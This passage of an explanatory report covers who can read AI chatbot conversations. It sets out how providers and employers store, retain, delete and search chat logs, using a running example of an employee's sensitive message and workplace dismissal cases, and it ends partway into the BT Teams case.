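# Privacy of AI chatbot conversations: who can read what people type at work and in emotional-support apps

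## Chat records and the people who may want them

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The company that runs a chatbot is its provider. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Google runs Gemini, Microsoft runs Copilot and Anthropic runs Claude. Unlike a conversation with a friend or a doctor, a conversation with a chatbot usually leaves a full written record, called the chat log. How private the conversation is depends on where copies of the log end up and who can get access to them. Those who may get access include the user's employer, the provider, courts and governments.

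*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. It found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and one in ten adults overall used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In a 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a broader category that includes entertainment and romantic chat.

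About seven in ten of Pew's respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but people seem less clear about the specifics. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites research in which users confided in chatbots because the exchange felt anonymous and free of judgement, and a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

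### What a chat log contains

Suppose an employee has been having panic attacks, always before meetings with her manager. She asks a chatbot what might help and how to word a formal complaint about him, and she attaches a few of his emails.

Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes who compared five consumer chatbots, counts six kinds of data that a chatbot conversation can generate. The first three are the messages on both sides, any files, and any audio if the user speaks instead of typing. The other three are metadata (data about the conversation other than its content, such as its time and length), "memories", and the signals that safety software attaches to a message.

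The prompt is what the user types or uploads, and the chatbot's reply can be just as revealing. An employee may write in half-sentences and get back an orderly account of her panic attacks and a draft complaint that names her manager. Someone who read only the replies could work out most of what she had asked. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also stores citations to the information used in a reply, so the log can point a reader to other documents.

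OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the following metadata: the internet address of the user's device, the browser, the date and time of each request, the device's name and operating system, the features the person uses and the general area the request came from. Metadata can reveal a lot about a person even without the text of the conversation. For example, twelve sessions between two and four in the morning on an app that deals only with anxiety strongly suggest that the person is struggling with anxiety at night.

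A memory is a short note about the user that the software saves from one conversation and uses in later ones. It may hold a fact that the user supplied or, as Christakis points out, a preference that the software inferred and the user never typed. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a saved memory as separate actions. Software also produces safety signals by scanning messages for signs of abuse or danger and attaching a flag or a score. It might flag this employee's message for possible self-harm, correctly or not.

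### From keyboard to stored copy

Microsoft has published the route of a message through its workplace chatbot step by step. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, a prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat goes first to an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates the later steps and runs safety checks along the way. If web search is on, Copilot composes a query of a few words and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, without the name of the user or the employer. In one of Microsoft's examples a user writes that the company may acquire Fabrikam, a fictional firm, and wants its finances summarised. Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", and nothing about an acquisition. (A very short prompt may go to Bing whole.)

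The prompt and the search results then go to the language model, which writes the reply. Before the user sees the reply, Copilot stores both the prompt and the reply in Exchange, Microsoft's email system, within the employer's portion of Microsoft's cloud. It keeps them for auditing and eDiscovery, the search and collection of electronic records for an investigation or a lawsuit.

Other providers arrange the steps differently, but with any chatbot, a copy of a message can be made in five places. One is the device. A chatbot's app or website normally displays past conversations, so anyone holding the unlocked phone can read them. TechSpot, reporting in August 2026 on chatbot conversations as evidence, includes a phone search among the ways to obtain them. On a managed device, meaning a computer or phone on which the employer controls software and settings, the employer's software may also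 examine what a worker enters. Microsoft, for example, sells software that can warn or stop a worker who pastes credit card numbers into ChatGPT, which requires examining the pasted text. Software can examine text without keeping it, but other tools in the same product family do keep it.

The browser is a convenient place to collect prompts because the text there is not yet encrypted. An employer can install an extension to collect them or, in Microsoft Edge, use a built-in connection.

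A message travels from the browser to the provider over a network, normally encrypted with a method called TLS. The operator of an office network can then ordinarily see which site an employee visits but not what she writes there. Employers can get around this with TLS inspection, in which equipment or a cloud service they control decrypts the traffic, examines it and sends it on. This uses a security certificate that the employer's own network administrator can supply, as Microsoft explains. The device must accept that certificate, which is easy to arrange on a managed device and harder on a personal phone.

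Providers also receive a copy, probably the one most users have in mind. They need the text to answer it, and most keep it afterwards for a period that depends on the product and the user's settings.

The employer's archive may also hold a copy, even when the employer has no contract with the chatbot's provider. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, can collect what employees type into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. According to Microsoft, it can store the prompts and replies in the employee's work mailbox, where an eDiscovery search will find them. Microsoft's *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* lists what a collection policy gathers: prompts, responses, the content they refer to, timestamps and the user's identity. The employer decides whether to store the text. If it does, an employee who clears her ChatGPT history does not delete the copy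 in her mailbox.

### The parties, and who answers for the data

A user wants the chat log to find an earlier answer again. An employer may want it to protect trade secrets, keep required business records, or investigate someone. The provider uses logs to run the service, catch abuse, and in some cases train new models. The outsiders in the second part of Christakis's study (June 2026) are police to whom a provider reports an alarming conversation, a state that compels the provider to hand one over, an opponent in a lawsuit, and thieves who break into the database. In one such lawsuit, over copyright, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give the other side twenty million ChatGPT conversations, most of them from people with no part in the case.

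How much access an employer or a provider has to chat records depends a lot on whose account it is. A workplace account belongs to an employer's paid plan, which is managed by administrators the employer authorises. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* focuses on the Primary Owner, a person at the customer organisation who manages its Claude accounts and can request exports that may contain conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns. A personal account is opened directly with the provider, under its consumer terms.

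European and UK data protection law calls the two positions controller and processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Commission gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it decides when to pay the wages and reports who has left or had a rise. The payroll company runs the software and keeps the staff records on the brewery's behalf, so it is the processor.

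With a workplace account, the employer is normally the controller, which decides how personal data is used, and the provider is the processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its workplace plans and encourages employees to take privacy questions to their own organisation. With a personal account, the provider decides how the data is used, within the law, so Christakis treats it as the controller. A provider can have both roles in a single exchange. Microsoft is a processor for the prompts and replies in Copilot Chat but an independent controller for the short queries sent to Bing, where different terms apply.

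The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats whoever determines the purposes and means of processing as the controller, even if a contract calls that company a processor. Its checklist for controllers, in *A guide to controllers and processors*, includes whether the organisation decided to collect the data and whether the data is about its own employees. A processor does not decide how long to keep the data or whom to disclose it to. On that test, an employer that chooses to copy its staff's ChatGPT prompts from their work laptops looks very much like the controller of that copy, while OpenAI remains the controller of its own. If the two use the data for different purposes, they would not be joint controllers, so each would have to justify its own copy.

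These labels determine who carries the legal duties. The controller has the heaviest ones and is also responsible for its processors' compliance, although the ICO and individuals can take action against either. The labels do not determine who can read the data, and a company can be the controller of data that none of its staff has ever been able to open.

### Existence, ability and permission

People arguing about chatbot privacy often confuse three questions: whether a record exists, whether a given person can open it, and whether that person is allowed to. The answer to one is weak evidence about the others, because the first depends on what the software stores, the second on passwords, administrator roles and encryption keys, and the third on law, contracts and an employer's own rules.

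Employers may hold chat records that most of their IT staff cannot read. In Microsoft Purview, an administrator can see charts of how often employees use outside chatbots, but only members of a particular role group can see the prompts and replies. Meta went further in May 2026 with a WhatsApp mode for conversations with its chatbot. Christakis reports that even Meta cannot read these conversations, because they are processed inside hardware it cannot see into.

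Someone may also be able to open a log without having any right to. A member of that role group could read a colleague's questions about panic attacks out of curiosity, and the software would allow it. Even people with a right to a record can't get it if nobody kept it. Microsoft warns employers that without collection policies, they will be unable to produce AI conversations when regulators or lawyers require them.

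The distinction is useful when reading what companies tell their staff. A company that says "We do not read your chats" is describing its conduct. It may still keep a complete archive that a dozen people could search tomorrow if the company changed its mind. An employer can also claim permission by saying "We reserve the right to monitor" without owning any software that would capture a prompt. Whether anyone has actually looked is a separate question, and usually the hardest one for an employee to answer.

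### One message in four settings

The employee with the panic attacks could send the same message from different accounts and devices, under different agreements.

| Setting | Account | Device | Agreement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Workplace account | Work laptop | Employer and provider |
| (b) | Personal account | Work laptop, a managed device | Employee and provider |
| (c) | Personal account | Her own phone | Employee and provider |
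| (d) | Account with a wellbeing app | Her own phone | Employer pays the app company; employee accepts the app's terms |

Her message is sensitive for two reasons. It mentions her panic attacks, which are health information she might not want anyone at work to know about. It also contains a draft complaint about a manager, who may be on good terms with the people who run the company's systems. Her employer will have to learn of the complaint if she goes through with it, but she would want to choose the timing and wording.

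In settings (b) and (c) she registered with her private email address. This matters because OpenAI states that it may tell an employer that an account exists if its owner signed up with a work address. In setting (d) she is using an emotional-support chatbot, a term that covers any chatbot people use for comfort, companionship or mental-health help, whether or not its makers built it for that. Her employer chose and pays for this one, perhaps as part of a benefits package. The firm that sells the app may rent its language model from a larger provider such as OpenAI or Google. If so, her message also goes to that provider, and she may not know it is involved.

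## Retention and deletion

If the employee deletes the conversation about her panic attacks and her manager, it disappears from her screen at once. Other copies remain for a retention period, the time an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. The provider sets this period for personal accounts and sometimes lets the user choose its length. The employer often sets it for workplace accounts, and Google warns people who use Gemini through work or school that they may not be able to see how long it is.

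"Deleted" can mean several things. A conversation may only be hidden from the user, in which case authorised people can still search for it and read it. Or the company may have removed it from its active systems, so that normal searches no longer find it, while a copy remains in a backup or a queue for erasure. For example, when an employer deletes something through OpenAI's compliance interface, which mainly serves to copy chat logs out of a workplace plan, OpenAI removes it from its search indexes but may keep the data internally for up to 30 more days.

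A deleted conversation may also be under legal hold, an instruction to keep records that an organisation would otherwise delete, because of a lawsuit or an investigation. Most people who press delete probably expect permanent erasure, after which the company cannot recover the text. The user can't tell which has happened, because the conversation disappears from her list in every case.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot deletes a message

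According to Microsoft's documentation, when someone uses Copilot, its workplace chatbot, Microsoft copies each prompt and reply into a hidden folder in that person's mailbox. The folder exists so that compliance administrators can search the messages with eDiscovery tools, and users and administrators are not supposed to open it directly. An employer can apply a retention policy that sets how long the messages must stay, when software should delete them, or both.

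Microsoft enforces the policy with a program it calls a timer job, which checks the folder periodically and typically takes one to seven days to run. When the timer job finds a message that has passed its retention period, it moves the message to a second hidden folder, named SubstrateHolds. The message stays there for at least a day, and the timer job erases it on its next run, typically another one to seven days later. An eDiscovery search can still find the message until it is erased. A message also goes to SubstrateHolds when a user deletes the chat in Copilot, but not when the user only closes the window.

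In one of Microsoft's examples, an employer keeps messages for 30 days and then deletes them. A user sends a prompt on day 1 and deletes it ten days later. The prompt moves to the SubstrateHolds folder, where it stays searchable until the 30 days are over. Erasing it takes at least one more day, plus the usual one to seven days for the timer job. The prompt remains stored for roughly three to four weeks after the user deleted it.

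In Microsoft's other example, the policy deletes messages after one day and the user deletes nothing herself. On a typical schedule, the message reaches SubstrateHolds on day 5 and the timer job erases it on day 9. Deletion can take as long as 16 days: one day for the policy, up to seven before the timer job copies the message to SubstrateHolds, one day there, and up to seven more before the timer job runs again and erases it.

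Whether a policy retains messages or only deletes them matters more to the user than its length. If a policy requires prompts to be kept for at least 30 days, a user who deletes one on day 10 does not change how long her employer can search for it. A 30-day delete-only policy sets only a maximum, so the same deletion would lead to the prompt's erasure within about two to eight days. An employer can also choose to retain messages forever, in which case the ones users delete stay in the SubstrateHolds folder indefinitely.

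Employees can't tell from Copilot which of these policies applies to them. Microsoft warns employers that the messages visible in the app don't accurately reflect what has been kept or erased, and recommends checking with eDiscovery tools instead. A legal hold on the mailbox, or another retention policy that still covers the message, suspends the final erasure.

The same policies can cover the prompts that Purview collects from consumer chatbots, so the copy in an employee's work mailbox may expire on a different date from OpenAI's copy.

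### Google Vault and legal holds

Employers use Google's equivalent tool, Vault, to retain, search and export their staff's data. Administrators could already use it to search and export conversations from the Gemini app, and on 11 June Google added retention rules and legal holds for them (Google, 2026). These rules and holds override users' deletions and administrators' other settings. If an employee deletes a conversation covered by a Vault hold, it disappears from her view, but Vault administrators can still see all of it.

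The change covers the Gemini app on the web and on phones, but not Gemini features inside other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail, because Google does not retain those exchanges in the same way. Some of Google's cheaper workplace plans do not include Vault, though employers can buy it as an extra.

Employers can set Google Vault to keep Gemini conversations for between one day and 36,500 days (about 100 years), or indefinitely. According to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, the period is counted from the last message in a conversation, and when it ends Vault purges the whole conversation. Each new message therefore delays the deletion of all the earlier ones. After the period ends, Google needs at least 30 more days to purge the conversation from all its systems. A new retention rule can take up to 24 hours to take effect, and Vault does not keep anything that users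 delete before then.

Employers that set no Vault rules still have a basic history setting, which keeps chats for 18 months by default, according to a Google notice reproduced in Devicebase's *Pre-configure Gemini app conversation history admin settings before they take effect* (2025). If the employer switches history off, Google still saves chats for up to 72 hours.

A legal hold, unlike a retention rule, has no end date. Google's *Place Gemini app messages on hold* explains that a Vault administrator can place a hold on particular people or a whole department, preserving their messages until someone lifts it. If the employee's complaint turned into a lawsuit, her employer's lawyers might place holds on her account and her manager's, and then neither could get rid of a conversation by deleting it. A hold can therefore help an employee as well as expose her. It can't recover messages that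 Google has already purged. Once an administrator lifts the hold, the ordinary retention rules apply again immediately, and Vault deletes any messages past their retention period in the next cycle.

Providers can come under a similar duty themselves, as OpenAI did when a court ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted.

### Incognito, temporary and locked chats

Several chatbots have a mode for conversations that users don't want others to find. These modes protect fairly well against someone who later looks at the user's screen, but most do very little to protect against an employer with a workplace plan.

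An incognito chat in Claude does not appear in the user's history or Claude's memory, and Anthropic does not train on it. If the employee used one, a colleague who borrowed her laptop the next day would not find the conversation, and Claude would not bring up her panic attacks while helping her with a spreadsheet, but her employer could still get it. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* states that account owners' exports include incognito chats, and that employers on the Enterprise plan can also collect them through the compliance interface. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, or longer if an Enterprise customer has set a longer period.

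An ordinary Claude chat may be safer at work than an incognito one in one respect. According to an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's export instructions, exports leave out messages that users deleted before the export began. An employee who deletes an ordinary chat the same day would therefore keep it out of later exports, unless her employer had already copied it. She cannot reopen an incognito chat after closing it, and it remains available for export for at least 30 days.

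Temporary chats in Gemini protect against the employer at some companies but not others, depending on whether the company uses Vault for Gemini. On 16 June 2026, Google gave administrators separate switches for temporary chats and for letting users delete conversations (*Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*). Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App* describes their effects. If the employer does not use Vault for Gemini, both switches are on by default, Gemini does not log temporary chats, and it deletes what users delete. If the employer does use Vault for Gemini, both switches are off by default. An administrator can turn them on, but Gemini then logs temporary chats and keeps them for as long as the Vault rules require, and it only hides the conversations that users delete. Google shows these users a notice that administrators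 or Vault users may still be able to see their activity.

ChatGPT also has a temporary mode, in which chats do not appear in the history, create no memories and are not used for training. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* adds that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Eligible Enterprise customers can collect temporary chats through the compliance interface for 30 days, even if they have set a different retention period for other chats. If a temporary chat is with a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) that sends data to an outside service, that service follows its own privacy policy and may keep the data for longer.

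The newest of these modes is the locked chat, which OpenAI began rolling out on 20 October 2026. Tronco (2026) reported in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that locking a conversation moves it to a separate area that opens with a four-digit PIN, or with a face or fingerprint on some phones. The chat no longer appears in the user's regular history or searches. OpenAI designed the feature for people who share a screen or a device, and it seems well suited to that purpose.

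According to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, locking a chat does not add end-to-end encryption or change how long the company keeps the conversation or whether it may train on it. Workspace administrators cannot reset the PIN or unlock the chat, but OpenAI includes locked messages in the compliance logs of its Enterprise and Edu plans, where an authorised person can read them without the PIN. OpenAI keeps those logs for 30 days, and an employer can download them continuously and store them for as long as its own policy allows.

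The PIN for locked chats restricts the user more than it restricts her employer. If she forgets it and resets it, OpenAI permanently deletes all her locked chats. Locking a chat does not remove anything ChatGPT already remembered from it, and anyone with an existing shared link can still read what she shared.

### Personal accounts

If someone uses her own account on her own phone, how long her chats are kept depends mainly on the provider's retention schedule. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the following periods.

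| Chatbot | Saved chats | Temporary or incognito chats | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons, and chats it has already separated from the account |
| Claude | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after deletion | 30 days | Training data, up to 5 years; chats flagged as violations, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years |
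| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen, and reviewed feedback, up to 3 years |

Microsoft's data terms for consumer Copilot depend on the version. Microsoft stores conversations in the older app for 18 months by default and trains models on them unless the user has opted out or belongs to an exempt group, such as under-18s. In the new version, released on 18 August 2026, Microsoft does not use prompts, replies or files to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

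Opting out of training shortens retention at only some providers. It makes a large difference at Anthropic, which may keep a user's chats for up to five years in de-identified form (without the details that link them to her) if she allows training. This retention period applies to chats she starts or resumes after switching the setting on. If she later switches it off, Anthropic excludes her old and new chats from future training but does not remove them from models already trained or training runs already under way.

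Google uses one setting, Keep activity, to control both training and saved history. With the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, but the user loses her saved history and some features, including the connection to her Gmail and other Workspace files. Google also keeps a temporary chat for 72 hours, and the user can start one without changing the setting. OpenAI says that how long it keeps data depends on the type of chat or file, the user's actions and any workplace policy. It does not list the training setting, so opting out of training does not appear to make OpenAI delete a saved ChatGPT conversation any sooner.

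Sending feedback can cause chats to be kept for much longer. If a Gemini user has turned Keep activity off and then reports a bad answer, Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years. If the employee complained that Gemini had made her letter too aggressive, Google could keep the record of her panic attacks for up to three years instead of 72 hours. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years.

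Safety systems can also lengthen retention. If Anthropic's software flags a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the score the software gave it for up to seven. A mistaken flag would presumably have the same effect unless someone corrected it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same two periods for workplace accounts.

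At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve the service and enforce its rules. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This helps conceal who wrote them, but it also means that users don't delete these chats when they delete their activity, because the chats are no longer linked to them. Removing the account details also leaves any names in the text, so an employee's draft complaint about her manager would still name him.

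ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately from the conversation, in an area called Library or Space, and deleting the conversation does not delete them. If the employee deleted her conversation about her panic attacks, the manager's emails she had uploaded could still be in her account.

### When an employee leaves

A person who leaves a job normally loses access to her workplace account, so she can no longer delete her chats, which usually remain. If a Microsoft customer deletes a former employee's account, Microsoft moves any Copilot messages that are subject to retention into an inactive mailbox. The same retention policy continues to apply, and eDiscovery searches can still find the messages.

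On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI applies the workspace's retention policy to the chats of people who have left. OpenAI saves workplace chats indefinitely by default, though Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more. An employer that never changed the default could therefore keep a former employee's chats indefinitely. If the employer rehires that person, OpenAI restores the chats to their account.

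Removing someone from a Claude workplace plan does not delete their data. Exports by the organisation's Primary Owner still include it. Any retention period that an Enterprise customer has set also still applies, but it does not cover Claude's memory of former members.

If an administrator removes a departing employee's Google Vault licence, a legal hold no longer protects her Gemini messages, and Google can immediately purge any that were marked for deletion. An employer that routinely cancels licences when people leave could destroy evidence that it was obliged to keep, or that the former employee needed for her own case.

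Leavers can also lose control of conversations unrelated to the job. Some employers require staff who join a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace to merge their personal workspace into it. OpenAI then puts all their existing chats and files under the organisation's control, and the merger is permanent. If the employee had agreed to this on her first day, the company would keep her private conversations from before she was hired, even after she left.

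## What an employer is able to read

An employer has technical access to a chat if someone at the company could read it using the software and administrator roles the company already has, even if nobody ever does.

Some employers can already search their staff's chats. Others would first have to buy a licence or get a particular person to switch on a feature. Their staff have more privacy for now, but they could lose it without noticing, and some tools, once switched on, also collect earlier conversations.

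### ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI offers its compliance interface, the Compliance Platform, only on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. The employer's software connects to it with a digital key, whose permissions determine what the software can collect. According to OpenAI, an administrator can grant access to some logs, such as sign-in records, but only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages.

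OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) lists conversations, uploaded files and ChatGPT's memories among the data an employer can collect. A December 2025 update adds that new entries become available within minutes.

Since 5 June 2026, employers have had to collect conversations from a running log whose entries nobody can alter. If the employee deletes her conversation about her panic attacks an hour after having it, the log should still contain it. OpenAI keeps log entries for 30 days, so an employer collecting for the first time could expect to find about a month of messages.

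Anthropic gives most of the power to the employer's Primary Owner, who can request an export, a one-off copy, on both the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's Compliance API lets software collect chats continuously, but the Team plan does not include it. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner can switch it on. The Primary Owner can then create a key for every linked organisation in a corporate group, and other Owners can create keys for their own organisation. Ordinary admins cannot see the settings page.

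Few people can create a Compliance API key, but Anthropic's *Get access to the Compliance API* warns that a key with permission to read user data can read every chat, file and project, including content the Primary Owner has never seen. The key does not expire, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it until the employer deletes it. Anthropic logs each use of a key, so the employer can check later which key collected data, but the log would not show who then read the chats in another program.

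According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, employers can also use the API to collect prompts, replies, drafted emails and document text from the Claude add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. If the employee wrote her complaint in Word with Claude's help, her employer could collect the draft even if she never sent it.

Employers do not have to write their own software to do this. Anthropic announced 28 compatible security and compliance products in May 2026, and its *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) now puts the number above 100. One of them, from the security company Forcepoint, imports past activity as soon as the employer connects it. Another company, eSentire, collects conversation content and investigates policy violations for its customers, so the first person to read an employee's chat might work for an outside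 company.

### Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompts and replies are stored in the user's mailbox, so an employer can search them without switching on a compliance interface. An investigator with the right eDiscovery role can add that mailbox to a search. Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that Copilot messages turn up in broad mailbox searches unless the investigator filters them out. Someone looking for emails about a manager could therefore come across an employee's prompts about him.

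A keyword search returns only the messages that contain the keyword, but an investigator can choose an option that adds the rest of the Copilot interaction from the 12 hours before and after each match. If the keyword were the manager's name, the search would find the employee's draft complaint, and the option would add her earlier questions about panic attacks, even if they never mentioned him. Another option collects the files that Copilot referred to in its replies.

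Copilot's memories are also stored in the user's mailbox, as entries among their contacts. Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory that Copilot formed from it, so a search may still find the memory. Audit logs record who used Copilot and when, but not the text, so an administrator who can see only these logs could learn that an employee used Copilot at eleven at night, but not what she asked.

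Google Vault gives an employer similar powers over the Gemini app. According to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*, a Vault user can search up to 5,000 named accounts at once, or a whole department and the units below it. The results list each prompt with its reply, the conversation's title, the owner's email address and the time. The list may cut long messages short, but an export contains them in full, along with anything from the same conversation in the 12 hours before and after.

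If the investigator enters dates, Vault returns every prompt and reply that the chosen people sent or received in that period. An inquiry into one afternoon's data leak could bring up whatever else those people asked Gemini that afternoon. Vault organises searches into "matters", roughly one per case, but users can search all the data their permissions cover from any matter, so keeping to the case depends on those permissions and the users' discipline.

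### Software that flags messages

With eDiscovery and Vault, somebody has to decide to look. Microsoft also sells Purview Communication Compliance, which checks messages automatically and queues suspicious ones for a human reviewer. An employer can set it to look for keywords or sensitive information such as card numbers, or use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise things like threats and harassment. It checks prompts and replies separately, so a harmless question can end up in the queue because of the chatbot's answer.

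A person can read the queue only if they hold one of three compliance roles and the employer has named them as a reviewer for that policy. By default, Microsoft's software replaces usernames with reversible codes, but the reviewer still sees the full text of the message that triggered the flag. If an employee's prompt named her manager and described last Tuesday's meeting, a reviewer who knew the team could probably work out who wrote it.

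An employer can also set no conditions and review every interaction with AI. Microsoft suggests that employers new to these tools might do this to learn how their staff use them. The main obstacle it mentions is that a large organisation could run out of storage. Its reviewers would surely run out of time sooner, but a company with 30 employees could read everything.

An employer can check Microsoft 365 Copilot this way at no cost beyond the ordinary licences, but has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing to check chatbots made by companies other than Microsoft.

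### Smaller business plans

Smaller companies tend to buy cheaper plans, which give them fewer ways to collect chats from the provider.

| Provider | Smaller business plans | Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Business: no Compliance Platform | Continuous collection through the Compliance Platform |
| Anthropic | Team: exports at the Primary Owner's request | Exports, plus continuous collection through the Compliance API |
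| Google | Some cheaper plans: no Vault unless the employer buys it separately | Vault searches and exports |

Employees of small companies don't necessarily have more privacy. At a large company, the people who can open chat logs may be lawyers and security staff who have never met the employee. At a company of ten, the Primary Owner of the Claude account may be the manager an employee is complaining about, and he could read her draft complaint in an export before she has decided whether to send it.

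### Personal accounts on a work laptop

None of these routes lets an employer into an employee's personal account, because the employer does not administer it. But if she uses that account on a managed device, the employer can copy what she types on its way to the provider.

Microsoft Purview can capture prompts typed into consumer chatbots, but only if the employer switches on pay-as-you-go billing and creates a collection policy with the setting that captures content. In most cases the employer must also register the laptop with Purview and install a browser extension, though it can instead use the connection built into Microsoft's Edge browser or inspect network traffic. Many employers that own Purview therefore probably capture no prompts from personal accounts.

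Microsoft supports browser-based capture for later eDiscovery searches only in its Edge browser and only for four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Copilot. Claude is not included, although an employer that inspects network traffic may be able to capture more.

On Windows computers managed through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, an employer can stop employees from avoiding capture by opening ChatGPT in Firefox. A feature still in preview blocks the same four chatbots in unsupported browsers and sends the user to Edge. Microsoft includes it in its large enterprise licences and in Business Premium, a plan for smaller companies. The feature can allow or block sensitive text and log the action, but an employer that wants to keep whole conversations still needs a collection policy.

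This kind of capture starts when the employer switches it on and covers only what passes through a device or network the employer controls. Unlike an export from a workplace account, it can't retrieve a message the employee sent from her phone the previous evening.

If an employee has stayed signed in to ChatGPT on her laptop, anyone who unlocks the laptop can also read her saved conversations, including those she had on her phone, because they belong to the same account. This requires no special software and works with any chatbot or browser.

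### The same message in settings (a), (b) and (c)

In setting (a), where the employee uses a workplace account on her work laptop, she should assume her employer can read the message. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise or a Gemini plan that includes Vault, someone at the company can obtain the full text or arrange to. With Claude Team, the Primary Owner can request it in an export. ChatGPT Business offers no Compliance Platform, but the employer still controls the laptop.

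In setting (b), she uses a personal account on the same laptop. Her employer can't request the chat from the provider as an administrator. If the employer has set up content capture for the chatbot and browser she uses, it can read her message about as easily as one from a workplace account. Otherwise, it can read the message only if someone opens her laptop while she is still signed in. She is unlikely to be able to tell from the screen whether her prompts are being captured, because an extension that only blocks card numbers may look the same as one that also stores prompts.

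In setting (c), she uses a personal account on her own phone. Her employer has no ordinary technical way to read the text as long as the phone has none of the employer's management software and she never opens the account on her work laptop. If she opens it there once to copy out the finished complaint, her chat history may appear beside it, and capture software may record any new text she sends.

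### How much employers look

In July 2026 the UK government began a public consultation on workplace monitoring. Its paper, *Make Work Pay* (2026), cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity. The figure was one in five employers in the ICO's 2023 research. Some of the apparent rise may come from differences in whom the two surveys asked and how.

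The government warns that estimates of workplace monitoring range from 20% to 85%, probably because surveys differ in what they count as monitoring, which industries they cover and how much their respondents know. Much of the monitoring they count has little to do with reading messages. Among workers in the ICO's research who suspected monitoring, 40% thought it covered timekeeping and access, and 25% thought it covered work emails and messages.

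These figures don't show how many employers read chatbot conversations. Nobody seems to have measured that, but the share is probably well below one in three, since reading chats takes more staff time than checking when people log in.

The other evidence comes from individual cases. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, the writer Sam Illingworth (2026) claimed on 30 September that there was no proven case of an employer reading what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplining them for the contents. Even if true, this narrow claim offers limited comfort. An employee may never learn that someone read her chats, and an employer can often act on what it learns from them while giving another reason. Most workplace discipline also never reaches a court, where outsiders could read about it.

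IBTimes UK reported in *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) that a Dutch employer checked the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave and found conversations in which he had discussed with ChatGPT how to negotiate a severance deal. The employer dismissed him immediately. A court found his use of the laptop during sick leave blameworthy, but not serious enough to justify immediate dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42.

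That employer read a consultant's chats and dismissed him over them. The case refutes Illingworth's claim only if the consultant had an enterprise account, and an employer can find personal chats on a laptop just as easily. The type of account may matter little to employees, because he lost his job over what he typed either way.

In July 2024, a woman surnamed Wu, who worked in an insurer's legal department in Beijing, uploaded a table of audit problems to an outside AI service to help with a presentation. The insurer dismissed her a month later. According to 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a report by a Chinese state radio channel, a court ordered the insurer to take her back and pay her lost wages. A superior had recommended the tool, no company rule forbade it, and the insurer could not prove any harm. The insurer objected to where she had sent company data, not to anything private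 or offensive in the conversation.

### The BT cases

Microsoft stores Copilot prompts in the same mailbox as copies of Teams messages, and investigators can search both with the same tools. The nearest well-documented parallel, a case about Teams messages between colleagues, therefore gives some idea of what could happen once an employer starts looking through prompts.

Around January 2025, somebody reported misuse of Teams at the Dundee contact centre of BT, the British telecommunications company. BT's investigators went through Teams messages from 1 October 2024 to 9 January 2025. BT then dismissed 12 people, including Jack Caird, a customer service adviser who had worked there since 2019. The details come from *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, a decision of the Employment Tribunals (Scotland), which hear disputes between workers and employers.

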